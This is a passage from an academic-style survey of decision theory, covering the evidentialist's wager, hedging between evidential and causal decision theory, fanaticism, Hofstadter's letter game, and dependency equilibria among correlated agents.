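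The agent needn't be convinced of this explanation. If its credence in the explanation is c, and it otherwise expects a match a quarter of the time, CDT gives at least one pair a probability of 1/4 + c/12 or more. Someone could then exploit the agent by offering a return just below $4.

Ahmed and Caulton (2014) examine eight hypotheses about experiments on linked particles. For three of them, they construct realistic decisions in which CDT conflicts with both EDT and the observed statistics. They argue that any credence in one of these three is a strong reason to reject CDT. They concede that the conflict does not arise under any version of the many-worlds interpretation, which holds that every possible result occurs in some branch of reality. A causal theorist could avoid the conflict by giving all three hypotheses zero credence, but it would be strange if rational choice required such certainty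 about an open question in physics.

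## The argument from uncertainty about decision theory

None of these arguments makes it certain which decision theory is right. Clifton's fourth reason for looking beyond CDT, the evidentialist's wager, starts from that uncertainty. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that an altruistic agent should usually do what EDT recommends when it conflicts with CDT, even if the agent thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. They don't try to show that EDT is true, since the agent follows it much as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

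The wager has four premises:

1. The agent should have some credence in EDT, because well-informed decision theorists still disagree.
2. An agent that is unsure which theory is right should hedge. If one theory implies much higher stakes than the other, and the agent's credences in the two aren't too far apart, it should choose the act that does best under the high-stakes theory.
3. Many other agents face similar choices and decide in similar ways. Under EDT, the agent's choice is evidence about theirs, which raises the stakes. Under CDT, the stakes stay the same, because the agent doesn't influence the others.
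4. The agent is altruistic, so it cares about the people whom those other agents help or fail to help.

### Moral Newcomb

The main example replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure for a fatal disease, each of which saves one life. One box holds one dose. The other holds ten doses if the predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and none otherwise.

Under CDT, two-boxing is better by one life, whatever the predictor did. If the predictor is nearly perfect, EDT favours one-boxing by about nine lives, since one-boxers almost always save ten people and two-boxers almost always save one. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, one-boxing saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives in expectation and two-boxing saves 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8.

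Suppose the agent has 1 percent credence in EDT and 99 percent in CDT, and multiplies the stakes under each theory by its credence in that theory. If it considers only its own boxes, one-boxing scores 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and two-boxing scores 0.99, so it takes both boxes.

Now add N other agents who face the same problem. Let d be the difference between the probability that each of them one-boxes if this agent does and the probability that they one-box if it doesn't. The stakes under EDT rise to 8.8 × (1 + N × d), while those under CDT are still one life. With a credence of c in EDT, one-boxing is better when

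c × 8.8 × (1 + N × d) > 1 − c

At a credence of 1 percent, N × d has to exceed 10.25, or 10 if the predictor is nearly perfect. Eleven exact copies are therefore enough. Weaker correlation raises the number in proportion:

| Credence in EDT | Others needed if d = 1 (exact copies) | Others needed if d = 0.01 | Others needed if d = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3 | about 230 |
| 1% | 11 | about 1,025 | about 102,500 |
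| 0.1% | 113 | about 11,250 | about 1.1 million |

An agent with a credence above about 10.2 percent should take one box even if nobody else exists.

MacAskill and colleagues think that future people will easily reach these numbers. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ more human lives. Only people who face a similar problem and approach it similarly would count, and their number is hard to estimate. But if just one in a billion did, ten million people would count, and a d of 0.01 would be more than enough.

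According to the tickle defence, an agent that knew its own desires might learn nothing more about the other agents from its choice, in which case d would be zero. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) replies, as Ahmed did for prisoner's dilemmas, that similar agents also respond to their desires in similar ways.

### Selfish agents

The wager doesn't work for a selfish agent. Such an agent doesn't care what distant agents achieve, so correlated agents don't change its stakes under EDT.

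A selfish agent may still take one box for other reasons. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem with a 99 percent accurate predictor, EDT favours one-boxing by $979,000 and CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000, so a selfish agent that hedges should one-box if its credence in EDT is above about 0.1 percent. If the clear box held $490,000, each theory would favour its choice by $490,000, and a selfish agent would follow whichever theory it thought more likely. An altruist who planned to give the money away, and who believed that enough other altruists' choices were correlated with their own, would follow EDT.

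The altruism also has to extend to very distant strangers. Wilkinson argues that any plausible moral theory counts distant effects as much as nearby ones. For someone who gives distant people much less weight, the wager works only if there are more of them.

### Arguments for hedging

MacAskill and colleagues offer three arguments that an agent's doubts about which decision theory is correct should affect what it ought to do. Many people would say instead that there is nothing to hedge, because the agent ought to do what the correct theory recommends, whatever its doubts. The arguments use the following variants of Newcomb's problem. The predictor is 99 percent accurate in the first two cases and effectively infallible in the others.

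| | Sure box | Other box, if the forecast is one-boxing | EDT favours | CDT favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost Equal Amounts | $980,000 | $1,000,000 | Neither | Two boxes, by $980,000 |
| Empty Box | Nothing | $1,000,000 | One box, by $980,000 | Neither |
| High-Stakes Predictor I | A stick of gum | A million doses | One box, by almost a million lives | Two boxes, by a stick of gum |
| High-Stakes Predictor II | A million doses | A million doses and a stick of gum | One box, by a stick of gum | Two boxes, by a million lives |

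Someone who is 90 percent confident in EDT should clearly take both boxes in Almost Equal Amounts, because two-boxing costs nothing according to EDT and might gain $980,000 if CDT is right. For the same reason, someone 90 percent confident in CDT should take one box in Empty Box. Neither theory recommends both choices, so the advice seems to depend on the agent's uncertainty. This is not a full case for hedging, since an agent could use its less favoured theory only to break ties.

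The High-Stakes Predictor cases address that gap. In both, EDT recommends one box and CDT recommends two, so there are no ties to break. MacAskill (2016) introduced the pair in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* and thinks it is right to one-box in the first and two-box in the second. Hedging explains this, because in each case the agent gives up a stick of gum to protect a million lives.

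The second case is weaker evidence than it looks. If the predictor is wrong even 1 percent of the time, one-boxing is worth about 990,000 lives under EDT and two-boxing about 1,010,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing. A commenter on MacAskill's early forum post about the idea, *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, suggested that people two-box here because they can't believe in a perfect predictor. The first case does not have this problem, but a committed causal theorist may deny that one should leave the gum.

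MacAskill originally used hedging to defend CDT. If people feel drawn to one-boxing because they have a little credence in EDT and see that the stakes are high if it is true, that feeling is not much evidence for EDT. Anyone who relies on the wager to explain the feeling should give less weight to Clifton's first reason, which appeals to intuitions about the same cases.

The remaining argument concerns paying for information. Someone facing Moral Newcomb can pay $5 to read a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. They will forget the book immediately after choosing, so it has no other use. Under EDT, buying the book and then one-boxing is worse than just one-boxing, and under CDT, buying it and then two-boxing is worse than just two-boxing. But refusing the book seems reckless when lives are at stake. An agent with 1 percent credence in EDT would otherwise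 take both boxes, so the book has a 1 percent chance of leading to a choice that is better by 8.8 lives. In expectation, it saves 0.088 lives, at a cost of about $57 per life.

*The Value of Normative Information* (Russell, 2021) examines the principle behind this argument, that learning truths about how one ought to act is useful in practice. Russell finds that the principle supports a form of hedging but is inconsistent with the equally natural principle that learning ordinary facts is useful. A defender of hedging therefore can't appeal to the usefulness of information in general.

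### Uncertainty about how to hedge

An agent that hedges between decision theories needs a rule for doing so, and it should presumably be unsure about that rule too. It then needs another rule for choosing among the possible rules, and so on. Under one candidate rule, My Favourite Theory, the agent follows the decision theory it considers most likely and ignores the rest. The agent would be overconfident to give this rule no credence.

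MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume that someone will solve it. They defend only the conditional claim that if agents ought to hedge, altruistic ones should generally follow EDT. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney tries to defend rules for acting under uncertainty against this problem, arguing that the regress forces us to accept at least one norm that applies to all agents regardless of what they believe. But someone who accepts one such norm could choose CDT as that norm, and would then have no reason to hedge.

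Nozick proposed evaluating an act by a weighted sum of its evidential and causal expected values. The weights represent how much force each kind of reason has, not the agent's uncertainty about which theory is right, so his proposal avoids the regress. An agent could be certain of Nozick's theory and still care about both kinds of value. Correlated agents would increase the evidential term just as they do in the wager, so an altruist who accepted the theory would also tend to follow EDT.

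### Comparing stakes across theories

An agent can't say that more is at stake under EDT than under CDT unless it can measure both theories' stakes in the same units. Such comparisons are notoriously difficult for moral theories. If one theory requires an agent to kill one person to save five and another forbids it, neither theory specifies how important its verdict is compared with the other's.

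MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are easier to compare. EDT and CDT both take the agent's values as given and differ only in which probabilities they use, so a life saved should count the same in both calculations. Some theorists instead derive an agent's values from its preferences. For them, MacAskill and colleagues use a general theorem of Joyce's to construct one set of values that fits both theories.

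A critic could say that this choice of units decides the matter in advance. A similar dispute arises over total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the average. If the two theories count equally in a world with one person, the stakes are a million times higher under total utilitarianism when a million people each gain a unit of welfare. The stakes are never higher under average utilitarianism, and some philosophers consider this a good reason to reject the comparison.

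MacAskill and colleagues reply that correlated agents can also lower the stakes under EDT. In their Evil Twin case, the agent will give the money from the boxes to a good charity. The sure box contains $10,000, and the other contains $20,000 or nothing. The agent's twin always makes the same choice, but faces sums half as large and gives to an "anti-charity" that undoes as much good per dollar as the charity does. CDT favours two-boxing by $10,000. EDT would favour one-boxing by $9,600 if the agent were alone, but the twin's choice cancels half of that, leaving $4,800. So either theory can have more at stake on the common scale, although EDT nearly always will if an agent has many correlated allies.

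A rival approach gives equal influence to theories in which the agent has equal credence. One way to do this is to rescale each theory's values so that they have the same variance across the available acts. With only two acts, the difference in value between them is then the same size under each theory, so the agent always follows the theory in which it has higher credence. Under this rescaling, the wager fails however many correlated agents there are.

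Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, shows the problem with this approach using the example of someone divided equally between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a mock religion that advises people to take it easy. Giving both views equal influence would give bowling as strong a claim on this person's time as saving lives. Equal influence would also remove the difference between the two High-Stakes Predictor cases, so anyone persuaded by those cases has to reject it.

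### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Weighting stakes by credence has a well-known drawback called fanaticism. A theory that the agent considers almost certainly false can determine what the agent does if the theory's stakes are high enough. In Baker's example, an agent is 99.999 percent confident in a moderate moral theory, which scores one act at 10 and another at 5. The agent gives the remaining 0.001 percent to a fanatical theory, which scores the same acts at 5 and 1,000,000. The second act has an expected score of about 15, against 10 for the first, so weighting by credence requires the agent to choose the act it is almost sure is wrong.

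A credence of 1 percent in EDT is not like that, given how many experts accept the theory. But the rule sets no minimum credence below which a theory can be ignored. If each of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people faced Moral Newcomb, with a d of 0.01, a credence in EDT of about one in a quadrillion would be enough to favor one-boxing.

MacAskill suggests in a forum post that people who respond to such problems by limiting how much an outcome can matter should apply the same kind of limit when they hedge between theories. An agent that capped each theory's stakes at 100 lives would follow CDT in Moral Newcomb if its credence in EDT were below about 1 percent, regardless of how many correlated agents there were. The cap blocks the wager for agents who are confident in CDT, but it also makes them ignore every life after the hundredth.

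Baker has two objections to limits of this kind. First, if two theories both have stakes far above the limit, the agent treats them as equal even when one has ten times as much at stake. Second, the agent should also be unsure whether to use a limit at all, and more is at stake if it shouldn't. Baker notes, with reference to the wager, that hedging over this question would tend to remove the limit. Baker suggests instead that an agent unsure about decision theory simply ought to follow the true one, so the wager would not arise.

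Other philosophers think fanaticism is less bad than the alternatives. *In defense of fanaticism*, by Wilkinson (2020), argues that anyone who rejects it must sometimes let a choice depend on remote events that the choice can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against it. If they are right, the wager's reliance on a low credence isn't a decisive objection to it, though the same reasoning would require the agent to consider any other improbable theory with still higher stakes.

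### Agents whose choices run the other way

Some distant agents may tend to two-box when this agent one-boxes. Others may be evil twins, who choose as it does but want the opposite results. Both kinds make one-boxing look worse under EDT. If they make up a fraction m of N agents, and the rest are perfectly correlated with this one, they cancel out an equal number of the rest, leaving a net N × (1 − 2m). With 1 percent credence in EDT and m at 49 percent, the agent needs 513 others instead of 11.

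If such agents were in the majority, EDT would recommend two-boxing. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the stakes under EDT would still be high, so EDT would still determine the choice. They add that an exact balance between the two groups would be a remarkable coincidence.

That last point doesn't help an agent that can't tell which group is larger, because the stakes under EDT depend on the balance the agent expects. Suppose a million others are perfectly correlated with the agent, and it thinks they are equally likely to be all allies or all evil twins. One-boxing is then as likely to be very bad news as very good news. The others add nothing to the expected stakes, even though the real balance is completely one-sided.

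A slight reason to expect allies is enough to restore the argument. If the agent is 51 percent confident that the million are allies, they count as much as 20,000 certain allies. Wilkinson argues that agents have such a reason, because each knows of at least one agent with its own preferences and way of reasoning, itself. He adds that an agent would have to be in an unusual position for most others to be its opposites. Evolution may also favour some shared values, such as a preference for happiness over suffering. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, goes further and suggests that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

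### Infinite worlds

Several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite and that every physically possible arrangement of matter recurs infinitely often. Infinitely many exact copies of the agent would then face the same boxes. This seems to make the wager unbeatable, but the copies would save infinitely many people whether they all one-box or all two-box. In ordinary arithmetic, ten times infinity is no larger than infinity, so EDT appears to be indifferent between the two.

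One solution compares the total value of the worlds within larger and larger regions of space and time, starting from the agent's location. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed that one world is better than another if, beyond some size, every such region contains more value in the first than in the second. By this test, the world where everyone one-boxes is better. Frank Arntzenius extended the idea to uncertain prospects by using the expected value in each region.

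With Arntzenius's rule, the stakes under EDT keep growing as the region expands to include more copies, while the stakes under CDT remain at one life. Any nonzero credence in EDT is therefore eventually enough for its recommendation to win. The choice of a common scale for the two theories hardly matters either, because the growing stakes would outweigh any fixed conversion rate between them. But this also makes the problem of fanaticism as severe as it can be.

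A serious objection to the rule is that it violates the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if the same people exist in both and each is equally well off in both. The rule can rank such worlds differently merely because people have changed places. For example, it would favour two-boxing if all the people saved by oppositely correlated agents were closer to the agent than those saved by its allies. Amanda Askell has shown that anyone who keeps the Pareto principle, along with some other plausible assumptions, must accept that many infinite worlds are neither better than, worse than, nor as good as one another.

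MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that views which avoid widespread incomparability will probably support the wager. On views with widespread incomparability, EDT may be unable to rank the two acts. CDT still can, because it compares two worlds that differ only in whether the agent saves one more person.

### If EDT deserves no credence

One objection to the first premise is that EDT's recommendations are so bad that we should reject it outright. The usual example is XOR blackmail, where a homeowner who follows EDT pays $1,000 even though paying can't affect whether there are termites. If EDT is certainly wrong about this case, it is false as a general theory, and an agent that gives it no credence has nothing to hedge against.

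Few people can be so certain. CDT also has a case that its critics consider fatal, Adversarial Offer, so the same standard would rule out both theories. The objection is stronger against hedging. Once the letter arrives, EDT favours paying by $999,000 and CDT favours refusing by $1,000, so an agent that weights stakes by credence should pay if its credence in EDT is above 0.1 percent. Someone who is confident that the homeowner should refuse has reason to doubt this way of hedging, even if they give EDT a little credence.

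The wager also works without EDT. MacAskill and colleagues say it needs only a theory that sometimes disagrees with CDT and, in some of those cases, takes account of non-causal correlations between agents. FDT meets both conditions, and it recommends refusing the blackmailer. In Moral Newcomb, an agent with 0.5 percent credence in each of EDT and FDT has the same reason to one-box as an agent with 1 percent credence in EDT, if the two theories count the same agents.

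Functional decision theory (FDT) may count fewer agents, since an agent's exact copies share its decision procedure but people who merely tend to think like it may not. An infinite universe would contain enough exact copies for this version of the wager, but the agent would then have to compare infinite sums.

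## How an acausal reasoner predicts other agents' choices

In a game, each agent's outcome depends on what the others do, so an agent has to forecast their choices before it can rank its own acts. A CDT agent forms one forecast, holds it fixed and picks the act that does best against it. An acausal reasoner makes a separate forecast for each act it might choose and uses that forecast to evaluate the act.

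Suppose each member of a group of 20 can either give every other member $2 or keep $5. If a CDT agent expects ten of the others to give, it expects to get $20 by giving and $25 by keeping, so it keeps the $5. An EDT agent might expect 12 of the others to give if it gives, and eight if it keeps. It then expects to get $24 by giving and $21 by keeping, so it gives.

The CDT agent can also use its own inclinations to predict what the others will do. If it notices that it is inclined to keep the money, it may infer that similar agents are too, and lower its forecast from ten to five. But it uses the new forecast to evaluate both acts, so keeping the money still comes out $5 ahead.

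Game theorists usually treat players' choices as probabilistically independent, on the grounds that no player can influence another's choice. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, call this inference a fallacy, because a common cause can correlate two events when neither affects the other. In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, the two criminals have worked together for years, so each may have beliefs about how the other thinks and may keep them when the police put them in separate cells. A causal theorist can accept that the choices are correlated and still not count the correlation as a reason for acting, as in Newcomb's problem.

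### The other player as a predictor

Lewis argues that the two prisoners in his dilemma, who each get $1,000,000 if and only if the other turns down $1,000, face two Newcomb problems side by side. The only difference is that the million in Newcomb's problem depends on a prediction and not on another person's choice. Lewis removes that difference in four steps:

1. Nobody has to make a prediction. The million only has to depend on some process whose result would be evidence of what the agent chooses.
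2. One such process is to build a replica of the agent, put it in the same predicament and see what it does.
3. The replica can be imperfect, as long as its choice is some evidence about the agent's.
4. Another person in the same predicament is an imperfect replica.

Each prisoner therefore serves as the other's predictor. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem because one-boxers usually get the million has the same reason to leave the $1,000 when the other prisoner is similar enough. The argument doesn't show that this reason is a good one, and Lewis himself would take the $1,000 even if he were certain that both prisoners would choose alike.

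Leslie thinks that Lewis failed to accept the force of his own points. Someone with an exact double elsewhere in the universe can throw a stone and thereby ensure that the double throws one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as causation for getting things done. But an ordinary fellow prisoner is not guaranteed to make the same choice, so the argument for cooperating with one must rely on probabilities.

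Critics have also questioned the equivalence itself. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, holds that only some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems, and vice versa. One of his reasons is that players can be nearly certain they will choose alike without taking their own choice as evidence of the other's. Badici (2023) examines this reason in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*. Suppose two players are each 99 percent likely to cooperate, for unrelated reasons. They will choose alike about 98 percent of the time, but each is 99 percent likely to cooperate even if the other defects, so EDT recommends defecting.

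Badici replies that Lewis meant players who reason alike, not players who merely make the same choice. Lewis's formula for the accuracy of predictors also handles the example correctly. The probability of a match is 99 percent if the agent cooperates and 1 percent if it defects, so the average is 50 percent, just short of the required 50.05 percent.

José Luis Bermúdez objects that players who are confident of being replicas cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently. Without those outcomes, he argues, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Badici answers that Lewis's argument requires a similarity only slightly better than chance, which leaves all four outcomes open. The strength of this answer depends on the payoffs. If the uncertain prize is $1,100 and the sure prize $1,000, the required similarity rises to 95.45 percent, and players who meet it will consider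 a mismatch unlikely, though still possible.

Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, argues that cooperation attracts people because the prisoners have the collective power to bring about an outcome they could agree on, not because of evidence about the other player. One-boxing may appeal to people because they assume, without good reason, that they share such a power with the predictor. If Hurley is right, the intuition in favour of cooperating supports EDT less than it seems to. EDT also differs from a rule based on collective power, since it recommends defecting whenever the players' choices are independent, however much they could gain together.

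### Hofstadter's letter game

The game with 20 members is a version of one Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Clifton's agenda takes it from Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). Twenty people receive the same letter, asking them to reply "C" or "D" without communicating with each other. Each C gives every other player $2, and each D gives its sender $5. The players care only about their own money. The letter adds that Hofstadter chose all of them for their rationality and their skill at strange problems like this one.

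Each player gets 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone plays C, and $5 if everyone plays D. But whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by playing D, so CDT recommends D.

For EDT, let p_C be the probability that any given other player plays C if the agent plays C, and let p_D be the probability that they play C if the agent plays D. Then

V(C) = 38 × p_C

V(D) = 5 + 38 × p_D

and C is better when

p_C − p_D > 5/38

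EDT therefore recommends C only if the probability that each other agent plays C is over 13 percentage points higher given that this agent plays C (p_C) than given that it plays D (p_D). Only this difference matters, not how cooperative the agent expects the others to be. If p_C is 95 percent and p_D is 90 percent, EDT recommends D, although nearly everyone else will probably play C. If they are 30 and 10 percent, it recommends C.

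The difference need not be the same for every player. EDT recommends C if the agent's choosing C raises the expected number of other players who choose C by more than 2.5. Three exact copies of the agent among the 19 other players would be enough, even if the remaining 16 players' choices were unrelated to the agent's. FDT uses the same arithmetic but counts only players whose choices depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure.

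With N players, the condition becomes

p_C − p_D > 5 / (2 × (N − 1))

| Players | Each gets if all play C | Difference needed for C |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $4 | 125 points (impossible) |
| 4 | $6 | 83.3 points |
| 10 | $18 | 27.8 points |
| 20 | $38 | 13.2 points |
| 100 | $198 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | $1,998 | 0.25 points |

Two probabilities can differ by at most 100 percentage points, so playing C is never justified in a group of fewer than four. Three exact copies would get $4 each by playing C and $5 each by playing D, so they have no dilemma. In larger groups, each C benefits more people at the same cost to the player, so weaker correlations are enough to justify it.

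### What it means for choices to depend on each other

The letter game shows how much correlation an agent needs but not where the correlation comes from. Clifton suggests three things it could mean for two agents' choices to depend on each other without a causal link:

- The agents make the same decision in most problems of some class.
- One agent's act is evidence about how many agents act that way in similar situations.
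- The agents run similar source code, so that the output of one program is evidence about the output of the other.

Even if two agents' past decisions usually matched, an agent's own choice may not help it predict the other's, because both may be responding to something it already knows. Two people who carry umbrellas whenever it rains agree nearly every day, but one who can see the rain learns nothing more about the other's decision from their own. Similarly, two agents may both cooperate when the stakes are low and defect when they are high. An agent that knows the stakes may then learn nothing more about the other's choice from its own.

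The agent therefore has to compare cases that are alike in every respect it can observe. Suppose it finds 100 such cases and cooperated in 50 of them. If the other agent cooperated in 35 of those 50 and in 20 of the other 50, its cooperation rate was 30 percentage points higher when the first agent cooperated. That difference would be enough in the letter game if it held for each of the other 19 players. But few agents have played many letter games, and if the agent looks at a wider class of problems, it may find agreement that doesn't carry over to the letter game.

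An agent can estimate how many others will play C without a record of any particular player, by treating its own choice as a sample from the group. Suppose it has no idea what fraction of the people Hofstadter would choose play C, and so considers every fraction equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, it should then expect two-thirds of the others to play C if it plays C, and one-third if it plays D. The difference is 33 percentage points, so EDT recommends C.

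Further information weakens this evidence. If the agent has seen n members of the same population choose in an earlier game, its own choice makes a difference of only 1/(n + 3), whichever way they chose. The difference is 14.3 percentage points after four observations, when C is still better, and 12.5 after five, when D is better. In a game with 1,000 players, the agent could see almost 400 earlier choices before EDT stopped recommending C. The calculation also assumes that the agent considers itself a typical member of the population. An agent that knows its own motives well may learn less from its choice than an outside observer would, and the tickle defence relies on this.

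Source code gives the strongest evidence about another agent's choice when both agents run the same deterministic program on the same inputs. When the programs differ, the similarity of their code is a poor guide to whether their choices will match. Adding a single "not" can reverse a program's output, and two programs with no lines in common can compute the same function.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, propose measuring the similarity between agents by how well their programs compress together. If two programs contain the same long routine, a joint description is shorter than two separate ones because it includes the routine only once. Agents can share routines because they have a common origin, as when developers build two AI systems from the same base model, or because they have arrived at similar solutions to the same task.

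This measure allows for degrees of similarity, but it doesn't show whether two programs tend to make the same choice or opposite ones. A program and its opposite compress together almost as well as two copies of the same program, yet when one chooses C, that is evidence that the other chooses D. No general method exists for finding the shortest description of a program, so a real agent would have to approximate it.

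An agent with access to another agent's code might work out what the other will do before making its own choice. Its choice would then give it no further evidence about the other's. So the correlation an agent can use depends partly on how much it has already calculated.

Agents that can read each other's code may not need acausal reasoning. Suppose each player submits a program, and the programs read each other before they act. A CDT agent can submit one that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. This choice of program affects what the other program does, so CDT can recommend it. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, uses such programs to show that agents can cooperate based on their source code without an acausal theory. The players in the letter game cannot do this, because none of them sees the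 others' reasoning before replying.

### Learning the forecasts

Meulemans and colleagues describe a learning agent that predicts its own acts as well as its observations, whereas the usual models treat the agent's way of choosing as outside the world it is learning about. The agent divides its credence among complete descriptions of a universe that contains it, and updates on both what it sees and what it does. Because each description also covers the other agents, supposing that it will cooperate can change its credences about them. It can then make a forecast conditional on each act and choose as EDT recommends.

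They also prove that if an agent starts by giving simpler universes more credence, its own way of choosing always carries some information about its environment, which may include other agents. This is because a universe of similar agents has a shorter description than a universe of dissimilar ones, so the agent has some reason to expect similarity before it meets any others. They don't quantify how much similarity it should expect, and a positive amount could still fall short of the 13 points that the letter game requires.

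Experience can correct only some of an agent's forecasts. An agent that plays C finds out how many others also played C, but not how many would have played C if it had played D. Two agents could therefore disagree about the strength of a correlation and never observe anything that settles it. They could test their forecasting methods on other questions with known answers and rely on whichever method did better. This assumes that a method that works on those questions also works on forecasts that nobody can check.

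Meulemans and colleagues prove that if each of their agents gives some credence to the true description from the start, play converges to a state in which each does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs about the correlations between their choices. They also define a stricter equilibrium for agents whose beliefs match the real similarities between them, but their proof doesn't cover it.

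### Nash and dependency equilibria

If all the players make conditional forecasts, each is trying to predict agents who are also predicting it. Game theorists deal with this by looking for equilibria, in which no player has reason to choose differently. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing its act while the others' choices stayed the same. The only Nash equilibrium of the letter game is for everyone to play D.

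Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, offers an alternative for players whose choices are correlated. Spohn had thought of it 24 years earlier but set it aside because it seemed "of doubtful sense". A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over the players' acts. For every act a that a player has some chance of choosing, and every alternative a′, the distribution satisfies

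Σ_b P(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b P(b | a′) · u(a′, b)

where b ranges over the other player's acts. Each side uses the forecast that goes with its own act, as EDT does. (If an act has probability zero, Spohn fills in the missing forecast by giving every act a small positive probability and letting the extra probabilities shrink towards zero.) The condition for a Nash equilibrium has the unconditional probability P(b) on both sides. The two conditions coincide when the choices are independent, so every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium.

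Robert Aumann's better-known correlated equilibrium also allows dependence between choices. But it uses P(b | a) to calculate the expected utility of both a and a′, so a player who considers switching from a to a′ doesn't change their forecast of the other player's choice, b. This applies the ratifiability test to every player at once, and in the prisoner's dilemma only mutual defection passes it.

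Spohn works through a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player nothing. Cooperating is worth 2 × p_C and defecting 1 + 2 × p_D, so EDT recommends cooperating when the difference exceeds 50 points. In one family of dependency equilibria, the difference is exactly 50 points. Each player cooperates with some probability x, and

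p_C = (1 + x)/2 and p_D = x/2

Both acts are then worth 1 + x. If x is 0.6, for example, the other player is 80 percent likely to cooperate if the agent cooperates and 30 percent likely if it defects, so either act is worth 1.6. Both players defect when x is 0. When x is 1, both are certain to cooperate and each gets 2.

Spohn argues that these equilibria don't require the players' choices to cause each other, because the choices can be correlated through a common cause. A player's act results from their beliefs and desires, and something in the players' past may have shaped the beliefs and desires of both. This explains how the correlation could exist, but a causal theorist will ask why a player should preserve it. Spohn accepts that players are free to break the link between them, and that they defect if they do. CDT recommends defecting, so Spohn's defence needs an argument against CDT,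 which the equilibrium concept doesn't provide.

The concept also permits many outcomes. Spohn and colleagues prove that if a combination of acts gives every player at least as much as some dependency equilibrium does, it is a dependency equilibrium too. In the letter game, universal D is an equilibrium that pays everyone $5, so any combination that pays everyone at least $5 is also an equilibrium. This includes universal C, but also a combination in which four people play C and get $6 each while the other 16 play D and get $13 each. For that combination to be an equilibrium, each of the four must expect that if they play D themselves, almost nobody else will play C. The definition allows such expectations, and an agent can't work out from it whether it is one of the four.

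Some dependency equilibria are bad for everyone. Suppose two players each choose "high" or "low", and get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. If each is sure that the other will do the opposite of whatever they do, both acts are worth nothing, so neither player can do better by switching. Spohn and colleagues suggest that players might restrict themselves to equilibria that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, but they leave open the general problem of selecting an equilibrium.

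Specifying which players' choices can depend on each other is one way to narrow the options. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) defines a range of equilibria between Nash and dependency equilibria, using a graph whose points are the players and whose lines represent dependence between them. In the letter game, such a graph could represent four old friends among 16 strangers. The agent would still have to find out who its friends were and how similarly they thought.

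### Players in different positions

All the players in the letter game face the same payoffs. Suppose instead that playing D is worth $5 to half of them and $30 to the rest. A player with $30 to gain needs a difference of 30/38, or about 79 percentage points, before EDT recommends C. Two players could reason in the same way and still choose differently because their payoffs differ, so a $30 player's choice of D may not be evidence that the $5 players will play D.

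An agent that reasons like the others then has evidence about the rule they follow, and has to work out what that rule recommends in each position. FDT faces a version of this problem, because players with different payoffs give different inputs to the same decision procedure. This makes it important to answer Schwarz's question of whether supposing one output of the procedure changes its outputs for other inputs.

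Simpler arguments for cooperation don't extend to cases where the players' situations differ. According to the "mirror principle", people in the same situation act alike, so two prisoners will either both cooperate or both defect. Spohn agrees that they should cooperate, but points out that mutual defection also satisfies the principle, and that the principle is hard to apply when the players' situations differ. Spohn and colleagues note that the economist John Roemer's "Kantian equilibrium", which also relies on players acting alike, applies only to roughly symmetric games.

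Their example of an unequal game is a small version of the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to divide $4 either evenly or three to one in the proposer's favour. A responder accepts or rejects the offer, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The responder has no act that matches the proposer's, but an even division can still be a dependency equilibrium because the definition doesn't require matching acts. It is one if the proposer expects the responder to accept an even division and thinks the responder is at least one-third likely to reject an uneven one. But when the proposer can choose among many divisions, every division can be a dependency equilibrium, including the most lopsided.

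### Bargaining and early commitments

DiGiovanni distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. The letter game is a collective action problem because everyone prefers universal C to universal D, and the only difficulty is achieving it. In a bargaining problem, several outcomes are better for everyone than conflict, but the agents disagree about which is best. If each reasons "I should hold out for the outcome I prefer", their similarity leads to conflict.

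In one bargaining game, two agents each demand a share of $100, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than that. "Do the same as me" could mean "demand the same sum", which would give them $50 each. It could also mean "demand what you consider fair". Both agents could follow this second rule and still get nothing, if one thinks shares should reflect need and the other thinks they should reflect effort.

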